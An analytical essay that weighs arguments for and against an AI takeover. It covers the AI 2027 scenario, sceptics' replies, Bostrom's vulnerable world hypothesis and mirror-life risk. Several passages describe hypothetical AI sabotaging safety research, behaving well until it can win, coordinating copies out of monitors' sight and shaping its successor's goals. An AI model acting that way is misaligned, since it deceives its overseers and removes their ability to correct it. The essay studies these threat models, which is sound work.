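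*AI 2027* is a scenario by a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who learned the field partly by reviewing work such as Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Unlike Karnofsky's argument, the scenario leads to superintelligence, but through the research of a great many fast copies. It also includes warnings. In the ending the group thought more likely, OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and somebody leaks them to the New York Times. A committee of officials and managers votes to carry on anyway because a Chinese rival is only a few months behind.

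In episode *50* of his podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Lifland why the AI doesn't escape. Lifland answered that outside the company it would find few chips it could take unnoticed, and that getting caught might turn people against it. If it stays, it has the company's computers, and first the company and then the government come to rely on its advice. It can also shape its successor. Lifland guesses that the AI puts at least a thousand times as much thinking as human researchers could into giving the next model the aims the AI wants.

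In this story, people have lost control by the end of 2027, although life seems fine for another two years while robots build factories. The AI kills almost everyone in 2030, when it no longer needs them. This process is slower than rapid destruction. Lifland puts the chance that a hostile AI would kill every human below 50%.

The authors' forecasts have also moved. When Lifland spoke to Filan, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that beats top experts at practically all mental work had gone from 2028 to about 2030. Lifland's was 2034 or 2035, though he thought impressive new models might make both dates earlier again. He also gave roughly a one-in-five chance that AI would take more than ten years to get from automating programming to superintelligence. A decade would give people far more time to respond than the one year in the scenario.

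Even so, the last step might be sudden. Karnofsky compares it to a civil war or revolution, where people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. As in Bostrom's four-phase takeover, the AI systems would behave well until they expected to win, so their first open attack would come late.

The share of AI thinking that goes into seizing power could also jump from almost nothing to almost everything in a day, without any new chips, if every copy changed its plans at once. Years of seeing a small and stable number of incidents would give little warning. This is a good reply to Grace's hope that people would learn from experience, but it requires the copies to agree on when to act without being detected. Human rebels find that hard, and other models may be reading the copies' messages.

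It would be harder still if the copies came from several companies. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely than the clear lead OpenBrain has, and that the other companies' models could help look for one that had gone rogue. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems doesn't protect people if the systems are willing to work together against them. Lifland considered whether three companies' models, all with bad aims, would manage to cooperate, and answered "probably, but unclear", because it depends on how similar their aims are.

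## The case that intelligence gives far less power than this

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky all assume that good enough thinking, or enough of it, gives power over people. Sceptics doubt this. Most accept that AI may become very capable, and some expect it to change the world as much as electricity did. But they think power comes largely from tools, money, allies, legal rights and other people's trust, and a newly built machine might have very little of any of these.

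### Chimpanzees and gorillas

People who worry about AI often argue that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, so a machine cleverer than humans would decide what happens to us. Bostrom made the point in a 2015 radio interview using gorillas, whose fate now depends on what people do. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, published by Notes from the Circus, objects that the gorilla comparison depicts helplessness without explaining how it comes about. Anyone who uses the comparison still has to explain what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who resist it.

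Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that comparing AI's advantage over humans to humans' advantage over chimpanzees relies on a mistaken view of history. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and beat them at some video games. Humans differ mainly in their ability to learn language, learn readily from each other and cooperate well within their own groups. Over a very long time, those traits gave people a language for abstract ideas and technology that each generation improves, which no other animal has. Humans therefore gained most of their power over chimpanzees long after the two species' brains had diverged. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics as people do now, but they had no mathematics because nobody around them could teach it.

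Some people argue that because a small difference between ape and human brains had dramatic effects, another small improvement would too. Grace replies that the small difference may have included whatever makes communication possible. A machine that has learned from human writing already has the benefit of communication, so it can't gain that benefit a second time.

Vinding calls language and cumulative technology "zero-to-one" differences. He thinks no later mind can repeat them, because a step such as going from no physics to some physics can happen only once. He also thinks people are much better placed to understand a superior mind than chimpanzees are to understand people. Physics, economics and game theory apply to any mind, and people can use them to work out some of its limits, such as how fast signals can travel between its parts.

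His history seems right, but a machine may not need to repeat either leap. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the cavalry of 1825 with a modern army. The cavalry came from societies that already had abstract language, science and improving technology, and the modern army would still have destroyed it. A gap of that size would be enough. The history is more useful for showing how such gaps arise. They have taken generations of work by millions of people, and to gain the same lead within two years, a machine would have to do that work very fast or find a way around it.

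### Alice and Bob

To make the argument about shared knowledge, Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. Bob can do more despite being less intelligent because he has inherited what Alice and everyone after her worked out, and because he lives among people who coordinate far better. Alice might see an occasional gathering of several tribes, while Bob has banks and the internet.

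On this view, a machine as clever as a human would achieve almost nothing by itself. Grace writes that this level of intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

Grace also doubts that intelligence matters much more once everybody can use the same knowledge, because today's geniuses live much as other people do. Someone twice as clever as anyone else may earn more and buy more of what is already in the shops, but they can't buy a phone that is twice as good. Each person adds almost nothing to a society's technology, and someone twice as clever would still add almost nothing. So Grace thinks people confuse a person with a society when they expect a slightly superhuman mind to have slightly superhuman weapons. She points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years.

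Grace concedes that AI can read, so it starts with humanity's stored knowledge rather than in the Stone Age. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people at extracting what they need from that knowledge, and at coordinating. If so, they may be in an even better position to compete with humans than a comparison of individual minds would suggest.

The main thing Bob would still have and the machine would lack is a place in society. Bob can own a house, sign a contract, vote and sue. Grace notes that a person's power depends heavily on whether they have a job, whether anyone listens to them and whether they are the president, and people may choose not to give AI systems many of these advantages. When an AI does useful work, its owner collects the money. The AI's discoveries mostly go to the rest of society, so they don't give it an advantage over everyone else.

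Grace says a moderately superhuman AI would have no more reason to build a private stock of technology than a household has, since a household does better by selling its labour and buying what it needs. This argument works for an AI with ordinary aims, but a hostile AI would keep its best ideas to itself, as would a household planning a war against the rest of its town. The AI might still sell many harmless discoveries while hiding a dangerous one.

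The humans facing a superhuman AI would have better tools too. Grace points out that an independent AI artist would make pictures much faster than a person could in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person with the image generators of late 2022. She expects independent AI systems to keep an advantage in fast-moving situations, where passing work between a person and a program wastes time. She expects people with good tools to do about as well on large one-off jobs, such as a major piece of science. People may also choose the tools because they can't be sure what goals an independent AI system would pursue. But the sudden final stage of a takeover is a fast-moving situation, where she thinks an independent system would have the advantage.

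### Whether clever people are in charge

Grace thinks cleverer creatures and people don't usually end up in control, as they should if intelligence usually beat other advantages. Elephants don't rule gnats, or have obviously more control over their environment than gnats do. Mensa, a society for people with high IQ scores, is not a major force in the world. According to Grace, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected representatives are, on average, only slightly cleverer than the general population.

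The comparison of elephants with gnats is weak evidence that intelligence gives little power, since elephants have never tried to rule gnats. People could wipe out elephants because people are clever and have a culture that stores what clever people find out. Grace concedes that AI would probably have access to that culture too.

The income figure is more informative. The average IQ is 100 by definition, and about one person in 44 scores above 130. Grace's range is about $200 to $620 for each IQ point. For someone who would otherwise earn $50,000, the extra 30 points would raise income by between 12% and 37%, and a promotion could bring as much. Grace qualifies both the income figure and the one about politicians with "apparently", and the top of her income range is three times the bottom, so the two figures support only a rough conclusion. Income is also a poor measure of power, since a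 party leader may earn less than a successful dentist.

Intelligence could matter more in politics than her point about politicians suggests. If, for illustration, elected politicians had an average IQ of 110 and the same spread as everyone else, about 9% of them would score above 130, compared with 2.3% of the whole population. Such scores would be about four times as common in parliament as in the population, though more than nine in ten politicians would still score below 130. Intelligence would then help a good deal in getting elected, but it would not come close to deciding who wins.

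Another problem with this sort of evidence is that most clever people aren't trying to take over anything. A mathematician may spend forty years on prime numbers and never try to become president. Grace herself notes that cleverness often brings the greatest success to people who display it, such as writers and comedians, and less often to the scientists and engineers who use it to make choices about the world. She allows that this may only reflect which professions give huge rewards to a few winners.

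A more serious reply to Grace is that humans are too alike for this evidence to show much. If all runners had nearly the same speed, luck and shoes would decide races, but a car would still beat everyone. Grace answers with chess ratings. She puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 Elo points, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at perhaps 400 to 2,800, relying on guesses from a chess website. The human range is then between about 0.7 and 5 times the size of the range below it, so it isn't tiny on either estimate. Computers played like human amateurs in the 1950s and took until 1997 to reach the world champion's level.

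Vinding uses chess in the same way. He puts a beginner at about 300 points, Carlsen's highest rating at 2,882 and the best possible chess machine at about 3,600. If that last estimate is right, the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* makes a similar claim about competitive games in general, that people who seriously try to compete are vastly better than ordinary players.

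These numbers do refute the idea that all humans have nearly the same ability at chess. But a gap that looks small beside the human range can still matter a great deal. Carlsen is 718 points behind Vinding's perfect machine, and under the Elo formula a player that far behind can expect between one and two points from a hundred games.

Chess ratings also measure a single skill, which people acquire through years of practice. A grandmaster need not be any better than a beginner at chemistry, law or winning friends. Nobody has ever been as far ahead of everyone else in all of these at once as Carlsen is ahead of a beginner at chess, so history offers no direct evidence of what such a person could do. Grace has shown that being very clever by human standards doesn't bring control, but this is much stronger evidence against a mildly superhuman mind gaining control than against a vastly superhuman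 one doing so.

Grace also separates two claims that people often confuse: that whoever has more control now will tend to gain a still larger share, and that whoever has more intelligence will tend to gain control, even from someone who starts with more of everything else. The first claim favours humanity, since humans start with the factories, the armies and the ability to switch the AI off. The case for an AI takeover depends on the second, and she knows of no theoretical reason to believe it.

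### The argument about corporations

Grace then applies the whole argument for AI risk to corporations. Corporations pursue goals such as maximum revenue, which doesn't match what is good for people, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual. By the same reasoning, a corporation should either destroy humanity rapidly or gradually gain control of the future. Corporations do cause real harm, but people mostly keep it within bounds. Because the same steps lead to a false conclusion about corporations, Grace concludes that the argument proves too much and that at least one step must be missing something.

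The software engineer Ramez Naam made a related argument in 2010, which Vinding quotes in his book *Reflections on Intelligence*. Intel used computers to design better chips, which went into faster computers that engineers used to design the next chips. Naam counted Intel as a self-improving superintelligence, but it didn't pull far ahead of everyone else, and its growth slowed as it got larger, as Google's did. Vinding adds that even a company of that size is a small part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest.

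A mildly superhuman mind is, by definition, no more intelligent than a large organisation, which also has laboratories, money, lawyers and thousands of workers. If such a mind could destroy humanity, a big company presumably could too.

No company has had a reason to try, however, because its customers, shareholders and directors would all die too. The good record of corporations is therefore strong evidence about what they want, but much weaker evidence about what one could do if its whole staff worked for years on killing everyone.

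Grace mentions other differences between corporations and AI systems. Corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and they may not be clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She replies that anyone who relies on these differences should include them in the argument about AI. That is fair, but people like Karnofsky can do this by adding the speed, copying and shared aims that AI systems may have and companies lack. An employee who discovered a plot to kill everyone with a disease would also have a strong reason to expose it, since they could die too, whereas a copy of a model would not fear infection.

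The comparison with corporations does little to weaken the argument about AI once that argument includes these differences. But the comparison is still evidence against the view that bad goals and more ability than a single person are enough.

### Capability and power

The sceptics' most influential statement is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a summary that the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that people reason badly about advanced AI because "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery words. They divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI might be the world's best designer of chemical plants and still have no power to build one, because it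 has no land, permits or workers.

They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, and supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They don't rule out a later stage but decline to predict it, much as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have predicted computers.

In another essay, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding similarly distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more electricity. They could improve the machines, but according to Vinding most machines already reach 15% to 40% of the highest efficiency that physics allows, so that efficiency can't be doubled more than a couple of times.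 This limit matters less for destruction than for economic growth, his concern in that essay, because a weapon doesn't have to be efficient.

He also objects to arguments that switch between the two meanings. If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, then of course the more intelligent side wins. But that doesn't show that a machine that merely thinks well would win. Yudkowsky's broad definition, which includes charm and leadership, is open to this objection unless he can show that a machine that thinks well will acquire those traits too.

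In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a long chain of events separates an improvement in AI from its effects on society, and that most benefits and harms come when people put a system to use. People can step in at many points along the chain. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, rewriting its own code, however quickly, wouldn't change a bank's rule that two managers must approve a large payment.

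Narayanan and Kapoor cite Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what 2026 would look like as an example of how loosely capability and consequences are connected. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but think he got the general direction of its social effects wrong, and they report that he conceded this. The example is good evidence that the effects are hard to predict, but not that they will be slow or mild. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that unpredictable effects make AI a more serious problem for governments.

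Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended the position without giving up its core. *At a glance* lists essays up to August 2026, including one arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan said that many bottlenecks stand between rising capability and its effects, including threats to human existence, and that he expects the changes to take decades. He also presented the case in *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

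Much of this delay comes from people deciding whether to adopt something. A hospital may take years to accept a new diagnostic program because doctors must trust it, regulators must approve it and somebody must pay for it. A computer worm doesn't need their agreement. So the chain that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a better guide to AI that works with permission than to AI that acts without it. Locked doors, scarce materials and the time physical work takes would still limit a hostile AI, but those limits don't depend on how slowly businesses change.

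The limits may also weaken. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of them "are (and should be)" external to AI systems, which is partly description and partly advice. A company that lets an AI sign contracts and approve payments has removed several of these limits. Grace describes a world where AI systems have no property or votes and people treat them with suspicion, but even there, there is a constant risk that they will persuade people to hand them power willingly.

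Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not clearly beat trained humans at forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A takeover would probably need both skills, because it would involve foreseeing how governments and rivals will respond and getting people to do things they will regret. If the best humans are already near the limit in both, two of Bostrom's six superpowers, strategic planning and manipulating people, would give far less power than their names suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* treats it as an open question whether AI forecasters will level off near the top humans, while a critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be.

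Even if the prediction held, a hostile AI could get a lot of help without persuading anyone to act against what they see as their own interests. For example, a courier who accepts good money to deliver a parcel is, as far as they know, serving their own interests. An AI only as persuasive as a good salesman could also talk to a million people at once.

Nearly all the sceptics' evidence, from Alice's pot of water to the IQs of politicians, concerns how people gain and keep power. Destroying things can take much less power. An arsonist can burn down a wooden town without the money or support needed to run it. Grace's evidence is therefore stronger against loss of control than against extinction, provided that some technology could destroy humanity without its user first needing much power.

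## Whether highly destructive ideas lie just beyond human reach

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been grey, meaning somewhat harmful or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knows whether such a technology is possible. People have not invented one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and they cannot uninvent a technology once they have it.

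In these terms, the route through nearby ideas needs a black ball that humans haven't managed to draw but a slightly better mind could.

### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear scientist, had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

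Szilard would have wanted to keep the idea secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. Any inventive student could soon have worked out the idea. A government might have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess why. It might have banned glass, but old glass would still have been everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people lose many cities and live under constant surveillance.

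Szilard would have been just as clever in that world as in ours. People survived because of a fact about physics that he couldn't have known on his walk.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people change how the world is governed. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things in secret, no world body can reliably solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

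Bostrom's standard for "devastation" is the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. With 8.3 billion people alive, 15% is about 1.2 billion deaths. That would be the worst disaster in history, but seven billion people would survive it. In his older paper *Existential Risks*, he counts even a world war as "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover. So the hypothesis could be true even if no technology could kill everyone.

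He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Why disaster follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | So many people can use the technology that some of them will want mass destruction |
| 2a | A safe nuclear first strike | A powerful state gains by attacking before its rival does |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Millions of people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons |
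| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody knows about the danger |

Type 1 is the closest to the claim about a hostile mind. But easy nuclear weapons would devastate civilisation because hundreds of people would each destroy a city, while one hostile mind would have to do all of that itself or find something destructive enough to need only one use. Bostrom's example of the second is a disease that five moderately skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after one release. He thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if this were possible, whereas most cities would probably survive if the same five people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb.

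### The falling IQ

Yudkowsky joked about a related idea in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). According to his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. He was writing about computing power, which he thought made AI easier to build but no easier to build safely. People often apply the joke to technology in general.

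Suppose the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world is 190 today and literally falls by one point every 18 months. On the usual bell curve, about eight of the 8.3 billion people alive would be clever enough now. After 22 and a half years the minimum would be 175, and about 2,400 people would be clever enough. So a machine 15 points cleverer than the cleverest human would find the lethal idea about 22 years before a human did, bringing forward a disaster that people were heading for anyway.

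IQ scores this high mean very little, and nobody has measured how fast the fall is. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that there is a fall. He has yet to see a data series for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking that shows small groups becoming able to do more damage, though many people in technology say they are.

A black ball might appear without any trend leading up to it, so Hanson's point doesn't rule one out. But it does weaken the claim that lethal ideas lie just beyond human reach. Ideas come at every level of difficulty, and the range between the best human and a mildly superhuman mind is narrow. If the minimum isn't falling towards us, there is no particular reason for a lethal idea to lie in that range instead of far above it. If lethal ideas were common enough for every range that narrow to contain one, people would probably have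 found some already.

### What the record can prove

How much does it prove that people haven't? Suppose, for illustration, that they have made 300 major inventions and that each had the same chance *p* of being a black ball. The chance of getting through all 300 safely is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If *p* were 1%, this would be only about 5%. By statisticians' "rule of three", if something has never happened in *n* tries, its chance per try is probably below 3/*n*. Here 3/300 is 1%, so the record is decent evidence that the chance per invention is below 1%. Now suppose people make another 200 major inventions.

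| Chance that an invention is a black ball | Chance of 300 safe inventions | Risk from the next 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 2% |

The record fits the last two rows about equally well, though one has nine times the risk of the other. Even the first row is unlikely but possible. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the next 200 inventions are safe.

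The answer depends a lot on what someone believed before looking at the record. Someone who started by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 100% as equally likely would now put the risk from the next 200 inventions at 40%. But that is an odd starting point, since it implies expecting half of all inventions to end civilisation.

The total risk in this calculation also depends on the number of inventions, however long they take. If AI systems took a decade to make 200 major inventions that would have taken people a century, humanity would face the same total risk in a tenth of the time.

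Another weakness is the assumption that *p* stays the same. A commenter on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Bostrom's paper, objects that the urn makes disaster look almost inevitable, because anyone who keeps drawing will eventually draw a black ball. With a constant 0.1% chance per invention, the total risk does climb, to 63% after 1,000 inventions and close to 100% after 5,000. But if the chance halves after every 100 inventions because people get better at protecting themselves, the total risk never goes above about 18%. The chance per invention could also rise over time if later inventions are more powerful, and the record doesn't show whether it is rising or falling.

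### Only survivors can look back

Some people argue that humanity's clean record with past inventions is no evidence of safety, since nobody could have seen any other kind of record. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each make 300 inventions. If each invention has a 1% chance of destroying its civilisation, about 49 civilisations survive. If the chance is 0.01%, about 970 do. In both cases, historians in every surviving civilisation look back on the same clean record.

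An example from the philosopher John Leslie suggests that this goes too far. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. He couldn't have observed a hit, since it would have killed him, but he would still be foolish not to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, a survivor can reasonably take into account that survival is about twenty times as likely in the safer set of civilisations as in the more dangerous one.

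Opponents reply that the prisoner was alive before the shots and survived a risk, but most people alive today were born after most of the 300 inventions and would never have existed if one of those had been a black ball. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters. It matters much less for the past few decades, because anyone aged sixty has lived through those years and could have died in them.

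Near misses partly get around the problem because survivors can observe them. If inventions that kill everyone were common, inventions that kill a tenth of humanity would presumably be more common still, yet people haven't accidentally invented one of those either. This is modest evidence for the safer rows of the table, but it doesn't apply to a technology that would either do no harm or kill everyone.

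Other civilisations in space would be even better evidence, but astronomers haven't found any. In a chapter of the book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, the physicist Frank Wilczek considers three explanations: life may be rare, advanced technology may tend to run out of control, so that civilisations are visible only briefly, or mature societies may turn inward and become hard to see. He finds the last two the most plausible. Because the absence of sightings fits all three, it provides little evidence by itself about whether highly destructive ideas are within reach.

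### When one better mind is enough

Even if a black ball exists, a mildly superhuman mind would get to it first only if reaching it depends on the ability of the best individual mind rather than on total effort. Grace pointed out that a machine slightly better than the best mathematician would immediately surpass all of society at proving hard theorems. But if a weapons project needed 100,000 people for three years, a machine that did the work of ten of them would shorten it by less than three hours. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project still took a great deal of work after von Neumann joined. She allows that a few people may have kept it from taking twice as much labour, and suspects that these were mostly the people who ran things.

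She adds that the number of people working on a problem matters. A field with only six researchers may contain easy discoveries that none of them has got round to making.

Mathematics is the best place to see whether AI can reach ideas that humans have missed, because a proof requires no laboratory. Much of the evidence comes from problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 he asked how to place dots on a flat sheet so that as many pairs as possible are exactly the same distance apart. He believed that no arrangement could do much better than one resembling a square grid. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved him wrong by finding a new family of arrangements.

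Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about the Erdős problems, was one of nine people who checked the result. In The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*, he says that, like most people, he had expected a proof that Erdős was right and had thought it was a long way off. His explanation is that mathematicians know a lot about a little, so a powerful technique from one field may have a use in another that "all humans have missed". A month earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro had reportedly solved a different Erdős problem in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Kevin Barreto, who was about to join OpenAI, said that people had overlooked the key step in that solution through years of work. The Indian Express also reports that, days after OpenAI's announcement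 in May, Google DeepMind said its AlphaProof Nexus system had solved nine Erdős problems.

These results are evidence that valuable ideas can lie just outside human reach. But in Bloom's account, solving the dots problem required knowing several fields at once, not thinking harder than any mathematician could. People already had the necessary techniques, and nobody had combined them. A system with ordinary ability and enormous breadth might therefore find things that the cleverest specialist would not. This makes a route to destruction through nearby ideas more plausible than a comparison of raw cleverness would suggest.

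The successes are less impressive when the failures are counted too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that in January 2026 a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of 1% to 2%, with most of the successes on easier problems. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that companies announce the problems their systems solve but not the ones they fail to solve. Companies also tend not to say how much the attempts cost or how much human experts helped.

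Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to remove these issues. Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult problems from 652 that were still open in August 2026. Five AI systems then worked alone on all 68, with a budget of $300 per problem, and had to write their answers in Lean so that a computer could check them. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

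Still, nobody had solved those two problems before, and a larger budget might have solved more. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians are studying what sets these problems apart from the rest of mathematics, so success with them may not carry over to other fields. Avi Blizovsky's *בינה מלאכותית ובעיות המתמטיקה של ארדוש* (2026) also reports that in October the best-known results had not yet passed peer review at a journal, although mathematicians and Lean had checked some of them.

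A success rate of 3% would be plenty for an attacker who could tell which ideas work. A computer can often check this in mathematics with very little computation, but checking an idea for a weapon usually takes experiments.

It is also unclear how thoroughly people have searched for lethal ideas. Armies have looked for better weapons for more than a century, so they may already have found the easy ones. But armies want weapons that defeat the enemy and spare their own side. Presumably very few people have looked seriously for something that would kill everybody, including themselves, and by Grace's reasoning, a slightly better mind has the most to find in a neglected field.

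AI companies could try to measure this ability directly by testing whether a model can devise a weapon that no expert has thought of. A model that helps a novice copy an existing weapon is also dangerous, but that doesn't show it can find new ideas. In mathematics, testers can set open problems and check the answers. That method fails for weapons because, although testers could judge whether a proposed weapon was new by comparing it with what experts already know, somebody would have to start building it to find out whether it would work.

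### Two dangers that people saw coming

People have found at least two candidates for a black ball by thinking, without any help from AI.

The physicist Edward Teller raised the first of these in 1942. A nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history, and he wondered whether it might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, reported the concern to his superior and ordered calculations. These showed that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this.

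Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, and at most 8. The explosion was 15 megatons, because part of the fuel they had expected to be inert reacted. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the scientists made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one, about whether the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere.

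The comparison is partly fair, because it shows that excellent physicists can overlook something important about a new weapon. But whether the atmosphere would ignite did not depend on the calculations, and an error by a factor of two and a half would have mattered in 1945 only if the atmosphere had been close to igniting.

Bostrom is unsure what the project's leaders would have done if the calculations had shown a 1% chance of ignition and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. Even with that warning, they might have tested the bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first.

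The second danger is *mirror life*. Many of the molecules in living things can come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror organism would use the opposite set. In December 2024, the biologist Kate Adamala and other scientists published a warning in the journal Science that nobody should create one, along with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had earlier regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after their own analysis. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reports that Adamala had been one of four lead researchers on a large American grant to work on mirror cells.

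The scientists reasoned that immune systems, and the natural enemies that keep bacteria in check, recognise other organisms largely by the shapes of their molecules, so both might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. It would be able to use fewer of the nutrients around it, but they thought a robust one might thrive anyway. They estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away and would take major advances and a lot of money.

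Nobody has observed such an organism, so this remains a prediction. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British government advisers have noted that the same difference in shape that might hide the bacterium could also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board still warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic.

The researchers responded quickly, holding meetings in Manchester, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and, in September 2026, in Singapore. Mint reports that the voluntary halt has held so far and gives five reasons: the field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, companies had not invested in the dangerous part, the community was small, no state had committed itself to getting there first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. Governments have been slower. Parker,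 Crawford and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, that governments had not yet set out any policy on the subject.

Mirror life supports parts of both positions. Scientists worked on mirror molecules for decades before they published this warning, so experts can overlook a very dangerous possibility in their own field. There may well be others, and a system that reads everything might notice them sooner. But acting on the idea is much harder than having it. Thirty-eight researchers signed a paper that anyone can read, and creating mirror life would still take a decade of difficult work, so a mildly superhuman mind would have gained almost nothing from the idea alone.

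A discovery by a hostile machine would be worse in one respect. The scientists who saw the danger announced it and stopped, but the machine would keep it secret and continue.

### Searching for defences

A common reply is that if AI makes a lethal idea easier to discover, it should also make it easier to discover the danger, a treatment or a way to detect an attack. Bostrom's theory allows for such defences, since a vulnerability opens when someone invents the dangerous technology and closes when people can afford good enough protection. But he adds that for some technologies, perhaps including nuclear weapons, no such protection may be possible.

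Yudkowsky argues in Bostrom and Cirkovic that defending against a weapon tends to take much more sophisticated technology than making it. People had guns for centuries before they had bullet-proof vests, and they still have no shield against a nuclear explosion. Countries instead rely on the threat of retaliation, which would not deter an attacker that wanted everyone dead and didn't mind dying too.

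His examples are all defences against a weapon that someone has already built, but some of the best defences work earlier. The safeguards proposed for mirror life include checking orders for synthetic DNA and refusing to fund the work, and both are far simpler than making a mirror bacterium. They work because people know what to look for. To stop a weapon that only the attacker has thought of, defenders would need protection that works against unknown weapons, or AI systems of their own that had found the same idea first.

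Defenders might have many more AI systems than an attacker. Yudkowsky grants that a majority of well-behaved systems could protect people from a few hostile ones, but only if no single system can do catastrophic damage on its own. He writes that whether one can is "not subject to human decision any more than the speed of light".

A defence also has to reach people in time. Yudkowsky's examples include smallpox, which armies used as a weapon before there was a vaccine. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, 184 years later. If the destruction were rapid, people would have at most two years to find a defence, produce it and get it to everyone who needed it.

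## How much can be designed without experiments

Attackers may also need years, because a new weapon, like a new vaccine, usually takes a lot of building and testing after someone has thought of it. A mind that could predict which designs would work could skip much of this work, so the claim of rapid destruction depends heavily on how far thinking can replace experiments.

### Three frames of a falling apple

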